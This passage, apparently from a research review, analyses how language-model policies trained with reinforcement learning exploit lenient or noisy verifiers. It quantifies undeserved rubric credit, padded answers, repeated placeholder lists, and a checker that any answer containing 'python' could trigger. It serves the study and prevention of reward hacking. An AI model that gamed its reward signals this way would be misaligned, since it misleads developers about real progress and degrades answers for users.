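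All six types grew more or less together, which suggests that the policy did not discover one particular trick, such as always naming the topic of a likely criterion. If it had, the type matching that trick should have taken up a growing share.

A vague instruction can't explain most of the undeserved credits. The training verifiers and the panel received the same grading prompt, which included instructions to consider every part of a criterion and the line "Only return true if all of the criteria are met." Crediting a criterion when part of it is unmet plainly breaks that rule.

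Under the prompt's one exception, an answer doesn't have to contain every item in a list that a criterion introduces with "such as", "for example" or "including". An answer that mentions only headaches can meet the criterion "Mentions common side effects, including headache and dizziness". A weak judge might extend the exception to lists meant to be complete, and two careful judges could disagree about what "including" means in a given criterion. But only 3.1% of the cases were incomplete lists, so the exception is unlikely to explain many of them.

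The number of criteria in each prompt also doesn't seem to be the main problem. The judges graded a whole rubric in a single call, but when the researchers had them grade one criterion at a time on a set of medical answers, their agreement with human experts changed by less than 1.5 percentage points.

### A rising rate or a shortage of genuine gains

The exploitation rate can rise even if wrong credits don't become more frequent. It is a fraction of new credits, and as the policy improves it has fewer criteria left that it can easily learn to meet. Suppose that 100 equally weighted criteria gain credit in the first interval, 39 of them wrongly. If a later interval has the same 39 wrong credits but only 21 deserved ones, then

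exploitation rate = 39 / (39 + 21) = 65%

This reproduces the whole rise in medicine with no increase in errors per interval. In science, 63 wrong credits and 37 deserved ones give the starting rate of 63%. If the wrong credits stay at 63 and the deserved ones fall to 21, the rate rises to 75%.

The definition adds to the ambiguity because it counts criteria that gain credit but not those that lose it. The policy writes a new answer at every checkpoint, so a borderline criterion can lose credit and later regain it. A policy making no net progress would still have "newly credited" criteria, and many of them would be doubtful.

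The model trained against the weak verifier eventually stopped making genuine gains. The table shows the reward the panel would have given at several points in training, counting only criteria that all three judges credited.

| Training step | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.302 |
| 150 | 0.358 | 0.339 |
| 250 | 0.379 | 0.357 |
| 350 | 0.379 | 0.355 |
| 450 | 0.360 | 0.353 |

The panel's reward stopped rising around step 250, while GPT-4o-mini's reward kept rising almost to the end. So at least part of the rise in the exploitation rate probably comes from the shortage of deserved credits. The flat rate under GPT-OSS-120B doesn't settle the question, because that policy was still improving for most of the run and a shortage had less time to appear.

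But a shortage can't explain why the two rewards diverged. If the training verifier's reward rises while the panel's stays level or falls, the training verifier is either giving more undeserved credit or wrongly rejecting fewer criteria. GPT-4o-mini initially wrongly rejected only 6.8% of criteria in medicine and 4.4% in science, so a drop in wrongful rejections can explain only a small gap.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), another study from Scale AI, measures this accumulation directly. The researchers also trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and rubrics from the same collection, but they used newer Qwen3 policies. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on questions outside its training data and had both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the answers. They counted over-credited criteria as a share of all criteria, so a shortage of genuine gains couldn't inflate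 the figure.

The over-credited share kept growing. On hard medical questions from HealthBench, a benchmark with physician-written rubrics, Sonnet's score for the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. On the science questions, Sonnet's score fell more than 21 points from its peak.

Yang and colleagues also print both judges' verdicts on individual criteria at step 600. GPT-4o-mini credited 87.7% of the criteria in medicine and Sonnet credited 48.7%. The two judges' disagreements were almost all in one direction, with GPT-4o-mini over-crediting 41.5% of the criteria and under-crediting 2.5%. If Sonnet's verdicts are correct, GPT-4o-mini's false entailment rate on the trained policy's answers was

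41.5 / (100 − 48.7) = 81%

In science the rate was 43.4 / (100 − 46.0) = 80%. These figures are far above the rough estimates of 14% and 28% for an untrained policy in the other Scale AI study. The policies, questions and reference judges all differ, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of training. But it does show that a verifier can look acceptable on ordinary answers but credit four out of five unmet criteria in answers from a policy trained against it.

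The gap between the judges could also have grown because Sonnet became too strict about a new style of writing. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and examined the answers. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. In science, every late answer reached the length limit, so padding or truncation may explain some of the steep fall. GPT-4o-mini still judged that these answers met nearly 90% of the criteria.

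Their proposed remedy gives further evidence that the policy had learned to attract false credit. They kept GPT-4o-mini as the judge but randomly left out about half of each rubric's criteria at each training step, so that no single criterion earned reward every time. At step 600, the over-credited share in science was 34.7% with the remedy and 43.4% without it. In medicine, it was 37.9% with the remedy and 41.5% without it. If the false credit had come only from the judge's fixed habits, changing what the policy learned should have made no difference. However, most of these conditions had only one training run, and the difference in medicine is small.

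A policy doesn't exploit every weakness. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a known flaw to the reward, such as a bonus for self-praise or for particular words. Because they knew the size of the bonus, they could subtract it and see whether the rest of the reward was still improving. The policy exploited the flaw in six of eight combinations of flaw and dataset, starting between steps 68 and 478. Exploitation tended to start sooner when the flawed behaviour already occurred more often in good answers than in bad ones. Near misses may be easy to discover for the same reason, since they have much in common with answers that fully meet a criterion, but Wang and colleagues didn't test that kind of flaw.

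### Checks outside the panel

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench questions, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. Both runs started from the same model.

| Training step | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 300 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

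With the weak verifier, the score peaked at step 200 and then lost about 19% of its gain. That figure is calculated from the paper's printed scores; the paper's text gives 25%. With the strong verifier, the score kept improving until about step 350 and then held. Neither the verifier nor the panel had any part in the questions and rubrics used here, and the results support the finding that training against GPT-4o-mini eventually did harm.

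By the same scores, the policy trained with the weak verifier was still clearly better than the untrained model at step 450, with about 62% of the strong run's improvement. Training against the lenient verifier helped early on, but a developer who watched only the training reward would have missed when it stopped helping.

The researchers propose a way to find that point without a panel. They show the policy the rubric and have it write answers, then measure how likely the same policy would be to write those answers without the rubric:

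self-internalization gap = average of (log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with the rubric)

Averaging per token keeps long answers from dominating. The gap is normally below zero, and it moves toward zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the gap peaked within 100 steps of the reward's peak. High correlations are easier to get when both quantities rise and then level off, so the timing of the peaks is more useful evidence.

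When the untrained model received the medical rubric as instructions, it scored 0.75 with the panel in this test, about twice the score of any policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as its verifier and not shown the rubric. So the untrained model could already meet most of the rubrics' requirements, and the difficulty was in knowing what they were.

All the exploitation rates depend on the panel judging correctly, so the researchers compared the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criterion labels per subject. The scores are macro-F1 for the labels "pass" and "fail".

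| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The paper reports that the panel agreed with the experts about as well as physicians agree with one another on HealthBench. But the panel did no better than GPT-OSS-120B, a verifier the study evaluates, and only about four to six points better than GPT-4o-mini. Some of the close agreement between GPT-OSS-120B and the panel may therefore come from recent models interpreting criteria in similar ways.

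Mahmoud and colleagues call their exploitation rates a conservative lower bound because the panel has to be unanimous. That holds if the three judges' errors are fairly independent. If the judges all tend to be stricter than experts, requiring unanimity won't correct for it, and the true rates would be lower than reported. Macro-F1 doesn't show whether the panel is too strict or too lenient. The experts also labelled answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not answers from a policy trained to satisfy a lenient judge, and those answers may be harder to grade.

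Each configuration was also trained only once, so the published confidence intervals cover the choice of test prompts but not variation between training runs. This matters most for small differences, such as the rise from 63% to 75% in science. The overall pattern is more reliable, since the rate rose in all four runs with GPT-4o-mini, including the two with larger policies, and in neither run with GPT-OSS-120B. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on a task where a program could compute the exact reward. It found that a lenient verifier did harm in every replication run, though the harm was not always statistically significant.

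### Better verification and worse answers

Even training against the strong verifier didn't produce answers that the panel's own models preferred overall. Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three models compare the final medical policy from the GPT-OSS-120B run with the untrained model, once with the rubric and once without it. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

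When they judged without the rubric, the models also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Lenient verdicts can't be the main cause, because the panel agreed that the trained answers met more of the criteria. The more likely cause is how the rubrics were weighted. About 90% of the weight went to criteria for what an answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and less than 9% to criteria for what it should avoid, such as false statements. During training, the share of the first kind that the policy met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of the second kind fell from 52% to 50%. Its answers grew from about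 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more incorrect claims. The researchers point out that these are correlations, and they didn't train on a rebalanced rubric to test the explanation.

The size of the drop also depends on the judging instructions. Without a rubric, the judge models were told to count false claims and to rate a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it favours the untrained model's shorter answers, and no human experts made the same comparison. On HealthBench questions, whose rubrics give more weight to avoiding errors, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points.

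The choice of verifier still affected these ratings considerably. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

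## Whether verifier errors average out in training

Training against GPT-4o-mini eventually made the Scale AI policies worse, but other researchers report that a policy can learn almost normally from a verifier that is wrong a fifth of the time. Both results can be right because they concern different kinds of error. Random mistakes affect good and bad answers alike and largely cancel over many training steps, but mistakes don't cancel when a verifier always accepts the same kind of near miss. Researchers disagree about which kind of error lenient verdicts are, and about what happens to near misses that earn full reward.

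### Why correct answers can still win

Suppose a verifier accepts an incorrect answer with probability a and rejects a correct one with probability b. An incorrect answer then earns a on average, and a correct one earns 1 − b. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, a single formula covers both:

expected reward = a + (1 − a − b) × c

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive the average rewards for correct and incorrect answers, assuming that verifier errors depend only on whether the answer is correct. If the verifier accepts incorrect answers at rate a and rejects correct ones at rate b, incorrect answers average a and correct ones average 1 − b. The difference is J = 1 − a − b, so correct answers earn more whenever a + b is below 1. With a = 0.15 and b = 0.02, correct answers average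 0.98, incorrect ones average 0.15, and J is 0.83. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the constant a drops out and J only scales the signal.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this implies for a whole training run. Let p be the share of incorrect answers that the policy writes, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the reward. In their simplified model of GRPO,

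rate of change of p = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

If J is above zero, incorrect answers gradually disappear. If J is zero, nothing improves, and if J is negative, incorrect answers take over. As long as J stays above zero, noise therefore changes how long learning takes but not where it ends. Late in training, p shrinks in proportion to 1/t² if the verifier never rejects a correct answer, but only in proportion to 1/t if it sometimes does. In the second case, ten times as much training cuts the remaining errors to a tenth instead of a hundredth.

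In their experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model that wrote Python code, accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But real training runs have a limited length, so errors can still lower the final score even when J is positive. Gupta and Joshi report that at J = 0.3 the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without noise.

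### How much random noise a policy tolerated

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained the open model Qwen3 8B on 374 problems from MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each. For a chosen share of answer groups, they reversed every test result, so that working code appeared to fail and broken code to pass. They then scored the model on 90 other problems using the true test results.

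The untrained model scored 0.487, and noise-free training raised this to 0.890. Reversing up to 20% of groups lowered the score by less than one percentage point on average, and reversing 30% lowered it by two points. Performance fell sharply at 40%. The 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could be larger than one point.

Reversing a whole group is a mild form of noise. It swaps +1 and −1 throughout GRPO's calculation, so if it happens with probability q, the average signal is 1 − 2q times the clean one, or 60% of it at 20% noise. Errors that affected answers separately did more damage. At a 10% noise rate, Plesner and colleagues' best score was 0.891 when they reversed whole groups, 0.864 when they reversed the results of individual answers, and 0.854 when they reversed individual tests, compared with 0.900 without noise. Most of these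 settings had only two runs.

Plesner and colleagues also tried a more realistic verifier, a language model that read the code and predicted whether it would pass each test. The best score was 0.871 when training against a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, though the policy still improved a good deal with the weaker verifier. These are single runs, and the two verifiers differed in both the number and the kind of mistakes they made.

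The artificial noise changed every time the policy attempted a problem, and Plesner and colleagues say it doesn't represent persistent blind spots. Their results are therefore good evidence about intermittent errors, at least for this model. Tolerance for noise varies between models. Gupta and Joshi describe a mathematics experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 76% without noise, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

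### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows a and b can also use the formula in reverse. Cai and colleagues replace each reward r, which is 1 or 0, with

corrected reward = (r − a) / (1 − a − b)

If a verifier accepts 15% of incorrect answers (a = 0.15) and rejects 2% of correct ones (b = 0.02), the correction gives each accepted answer a reward of 1.02 and each rejected answer −0.18. Incorrect answers then average 0 and correct answers average 1, so the correction restores the true reward on average. When a + b is close to 1, however, the small denominator (1 − a − b) makes individual rewards very large and training unstable.

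GRPO's subtraction and division would cancel this correction by removing any rescaling of the rewards, so Cai and colleagues apply it afterward. They also propose a "forward" correction, which gives accepted answers a weight of b and rejected ones a weight of b − 1. This correction needs only the false-negative rate, b, which a developer can estimate during training by sending some of the rejected answers to a second verifier.

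Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction reached a score of 31.2, compared with 20.4 without it, when a verifier rejected correct mathematics answers because of their format. With real verifiers, the corrections added 1.2 to 2.8 points. Both results concern verifiers that mainly reject correct answers, the opposite of leniency. In another experiment, the forward correction failed even when it used the true error rates, because the wrong answers that earned reward were the ones the model tended to give.

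### When the same near misses pass every time

Researchers who expect training to amplify verifier errors dispute the assumption that these errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. For example, Ray (2026) found in *Before the Model Learns the Bug* that bugs in simple checkers let through recognisable families of wrong answers rather than a random sample. Lenient verdicts are also not random, because they fall on near misses.

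Suppose 20% of a policy's answers are correct, 30% are near misses and 50% are clear failures, and the verifier rejects only the clear failures. Training eliminates those failures. If it treats all accepted answers alike, the shares of correct answers and near misses both double, to 40% and 60%.

| Stage of training | Correct | Near misses | Clear failures | Incorrect answers accepted (a) | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
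| Start | 20% | 30% | 50% | 37.5% | 0.625 |
| Later | 36% | 54% | 10% | 84% | 0.16 |
| End | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% | 0 |

At the start, J is well above zero, so a developer who measured it only then would expect accuracy to approach 100%. But as the failures disappear, near misses make up a growing share of the incorrect answers, and J falls to zero. Rad and colleagues allow for error rates that change during training, so their mathematics also predicts that learning stops at this point.

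Correcting the reward doesn't help, even with the true starting error rates. Accepted answers get (1 − 0.375) / 0.625 = 1 and rejected ones get −0.6. Incorrect answers then average zero, as they should, but each near miss still gets the same reward as a correct answer.

Now suppose that the verifier accepts each near miss at random, with a probability of only 15%, and that each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of answer by its average reward, which is a simplification of GRPO. After one round, the ratio of correct answers to near misses is 20 to 4.5 (30 × 0.15). Each later round multiplies the near misses by 0.15 again, so they soon vanish. But a verifier can also accept 15% of near misses by always accepting the same ones and rejecting the rest. The ones it accepts then earn full reward in every round.

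| Rounds of training | Correct answers, random 15% accepted | Correct answers, same 15% always accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 82% | 82% |
| 2 | 97% | 82% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 82% |

Both verifiers have the same false entailment rate before training and give the same result after one round, so a developer could not tell from either figure which kind of verifier they had.

Some persistent errors sharply reduce the trained model's accuracy. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, summarised by Gupta and Joshi, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". The trained model's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct checker. When a different trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. This is consistent with the average rewards, since the trigger earned half a reward on average, less than a correct answer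 earns. But on a question where the model almost never writes a correct answer, a near miss that the checker accepts half the time is still its best way to earn reward.

### Whether the ratio itself shifts

The unchanged ratio of 2 to 3 is more than a simplification. It follows exactly when training reaches the best trade-off between reward and a penalty for moving away from the starting model. At that point,

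final probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Two answers with the same reward grow by the same factor, so the policy inherits its mix of correct answers and accepted errors from the starting model. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, compare this to a filter, which removes rejected answers without rearranging the accepted ones.

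Actual training takes small steps and often has no such penalty, so the ratio can change. On a single question, the more common of two accepted answers tends to gain on the other. If the correct answer in the example were one sentence with a probability of 20%, a single near miss with a probability of 30% would gain on it. If that 30% were instead split evenly among ten different near misses, the correct answer would gain on each of them.

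Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a general condition for accepted errors to become more common relative to correct answers. They split the change into two effects. One always favours the errors, and strengthens as they make up more of the accepted answers. The other depends on what the policy learns from its correct answers, and can favour either the errors or the correct answers. For example, a policy might learn that specific claims pass more often than vague ones. If near misses are more specific than correct answers, learning this makes them relatively more common. Reward can then rise while accuracy falls. If the verifier's acceptance rate rises from 50% to 80% while errors go from 60% to 80% of accepted answers, correct answers drop from 20% to 16% of all answers.

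### What questions teach one another

A language model uses the same weights for every question, so what it learns from one question affects its answers to others. Li and colleagues studied this effect with a very small model (about 100,000 parameters) and 64 single-digit multiplication problems. The only possible answers were the 100 two-digit strings, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability of each answer throughout training.

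For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct product and one wrong answer. In some runs the wrong answer was different for each problem, and in others many or all of the problems shared the same one. The false-positive rate was the same in every run. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| | Share of rewarded answers that were wrong | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.8% | 44.1% |
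| After training, different wrong answer for each problem | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| After training, same wrong answer for all 64 problems | 16.0% | 84.0% |

Training therefore suppressed the isolated errors. If the verifier accepts a certain wrong answer on only one problem, training on that problem pushes the shared weights toward the answer, but training on the other 63 pushes them away. Nothing pushes them away if the verifier accepts the answer on every problem. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model, the number of problems sharing an error no longer made a difference.

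The rise from 12.8% to 16.0% is not convincing by itself, because the ten final values ranged from 2% to 56% and their median, 11%, was below the starting level. The amplification was clear with GRPO. The share of wrong answers rose by 66 percentage points when the verifier accepted the same error on every problem, and fell by 10 points when it accepted a different error on each. Training switched from suppressing the error to amplifying it when about 27% of the problems shared it. At the highest learning rates, training amplified even isolated errors.

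The same study took a verifier that accepted both a shared error and isolated ones, and compared two repairs that each removed the same number of wrong acceptances. Removing the shared error led to a true accuracy of 98.7%, compared with 90.9% for removing the isolated ones. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew from 8 points to 38.

### Errors that came with the tests

Li and colleagues put the errors into their verifier and trained the starting model to make them. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors already present in MBPP's original tests, which accepted some broken programs. He trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO on 250 tasks, using the original tests as the reward in five runs and about a hundred newer tests per task in another five. He preregistered the main comparison, fixing the method and the criterion for success before collecting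 the data.

After 400 steps, the models trained on the newer tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher on 292 other tasks than those trained on the weaker tests, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. This met the preregistered criterion of a gap below 1.5 points. The weaker tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training, so the reward overstated progress but did not visibly harm the model.

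The errors didn't grow either. The share of rewarded programs that failed the newer tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Runs of 800 steps with two other small models also showed no growth, though a moderate rise in one of them could have gone undetected. The untrained models already made the same mistakes, as expected if the trained models inherited them. For 9 of the 11 most persistent errors, the characteristic wrong output made up at least as large a share of accepted errors before training as after.

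Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs from the main model that had failed the newer tests, and judged 48% of them to be truly wrong. Most of the others failed because of faults in the newer tests or similar causes. Truly wrong programs therefore made up only about 7% of the rewarded ones, so even perfect inheritance would do little harm. Inheritance can still limit the policy severely if near misses are common at the start. In the 20/30/50 example, it leaves 60% of the answers wrong.

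The policies also learned little overall. Accuracy on the other tasks rose by roughly 1.6 to 2.9 points, and the data barely exclude a difference of 0.75 points, which would be a substantial part of that improvement. These results seem to conflict with the Scale AI runs, where undeserved credit kept growing. But longer answers could earn more credit in those runs, while a program has to pass a few fixed tests.

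### One exact verifier, damaged in seven ways

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* compares random and lenient errors on the same task. The model being trained explains why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request by naming which of ten features, such as the user's role, determined the decision. Software can calculate the correct reasons exactly. The exact reward combines the share of named features that mattered with how completely the answer covers a sufficient set of reasons. The researchers weakened this reward in seven ways and trained the model for 150 steps with each version. The starting score was 0.731. Where the table has two scores, they come from two runs.

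| Reward used in training | True score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Can't distinguish some related features | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Lacks one of the access rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| LLM judge identifies the named features | 0.865 |
| Random errors in 5% of features | 0.821 |
| Random errors in 15% of features | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Random errors in 30% of features | 0.641 |
| Checks only "allowed" or "blocked" | 0.714 |
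| No penalty for irrelevant features | 0.692 |
| Accepts any set that includes enough reasons | 0.667, 0.639 |

The leniency of the last two rewards resembles accepting a claim with an unsupported detail attached, and in both cases the policy learned to pad its answers. Under the last reward, it named about eight features when only about three mattered, and in one run it scored 0.940 with the lenient verifier when its true score was 0.667.

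Random errors did about as much damage at the 15% level. With ten features, however, a verifier with this error rate makes at least one error on 80% of answers (1 − 0.85¹⁰ = 0.80). The noisy verifier also scored its policy below the true value, which gives a developer some warning, whereas the lenient verifier's scores showed almost complete success.

The LLM judge did no measurable harm, but this was one run, and the judge had to recognise which features an explanation named, which is easier than deciding whether a source supports a claim. The damage from the most lenient reward also varied widely between software setups. Compared with exact training, it lowered performance by about 0.22 in the original setup and by between 0.02 and 0.10 in a second.

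### From code and rules to support judgments

Most of this evidence comes from code, arithmetic or explicit rules. The amplification argument applies to support verifiers only if they repeatedly give near misses the same verdict. NLI classifiers do, since they normally give the same pair of texts the same score. LLM judges vary more, but in the fixed-evidence study, taking five verdicts on each claim didn't help a judge on claims without enough evidence, which suggests that the judge mostly repeated its mistakes.

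Whether errors average out also depends on the kind of leniency. A tendency to accept plausible details that the source omits would affect almost every source, just as the same wrong answer was accepted for all 64 multiplication problems. Accepting a traffic offence based on background knowledge of the statute is a more isolated mistake. If the small model's results carry over, training would amplify the general tendency and suppress the isolated mistake. But the small model's shared error was the same two digits every time, whereas an invented detail is a different sentence for each source. Li and colleagues didn't test whether a general habit spreads in the same way.

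Near misses must also earn as much as supported answers. That happens with a yes-or-no reward, but a graded one can separate them. The summarisation experiment by Roit and colleagues, which used an NLI classifier as the reward, is the most direct test described here. Its reward was the logarithm of the entailment probability. With the weak penalty (α = 0.1), the filter formula becomes

final probability ∝ starting probability × P(entailment)⁹

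If the classifier gives a supported summary 0.95 and a near miss 0.60, the supported summary's probability relative to the near miss rises by a factor of (0.95 / 0.60)⁹, or about 60, at the theoretical optimum. Only near misses that score as high as supported summaries remain as likely relative to them as before training.

The acceptance rates and human ratings from that experiment fit this. Before reinforcement learning, at least 57% of the summaries that the classifier accepted were unsupported:

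(63.9 − 27.3) / 63.9 = 57%

After training with the weak penalty, the share was at most 46%, even if the classifier accepted every unsupported summary:

(100 − 56.6) / 94.7 = 46%

The mix therefore improved even though the classifier's false entailment rate probably rose. This improvement would not be expected under either a fixed ratio or amplification. Its size is uncertain because only 100 articles had human ratings.

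Totals like these can also change when the ratio of near misses to correct answers stays fixed on every question. Suppose one question starts with 10% correct answers and 30% near misses, and another with 60% and 20%. With 100 answers to each question, the verifier accepts 120, of which 50, or 42%, are near misses. Once training has removed all the rejected answers, near misses make up 75% of the answers to the first question and 25% of those to the second, an average of 50%. Because the total rose by 8 points with no change in either ratio, researchers need to compare the ratios question by question.

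A cleaner experiment would train one policy on a support verifier's own verdicts and another on verdicts with random errors at the same rates. People would label both policies' accepted answers before and after training. The two policies should finish with similar shares of near misses if the verifier's leniency is mostly random, but the first should keep more of them if the leniency is persistent.

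The training record can't replace the labels. Moya and colleagues prove that if a verifier accepts two answers, its output can't show which one is wrong. Swapping the labels "correct" and "accepted error" would leave every reward in the log unchanged. A developer therefore has to check a sample of accepted answers by other means. With 200 labelled answers at each of two checkpoints, a rise in near misses from 40% to 60% would be easy to detect, but a rise from 40% to 45% could easily be chance.
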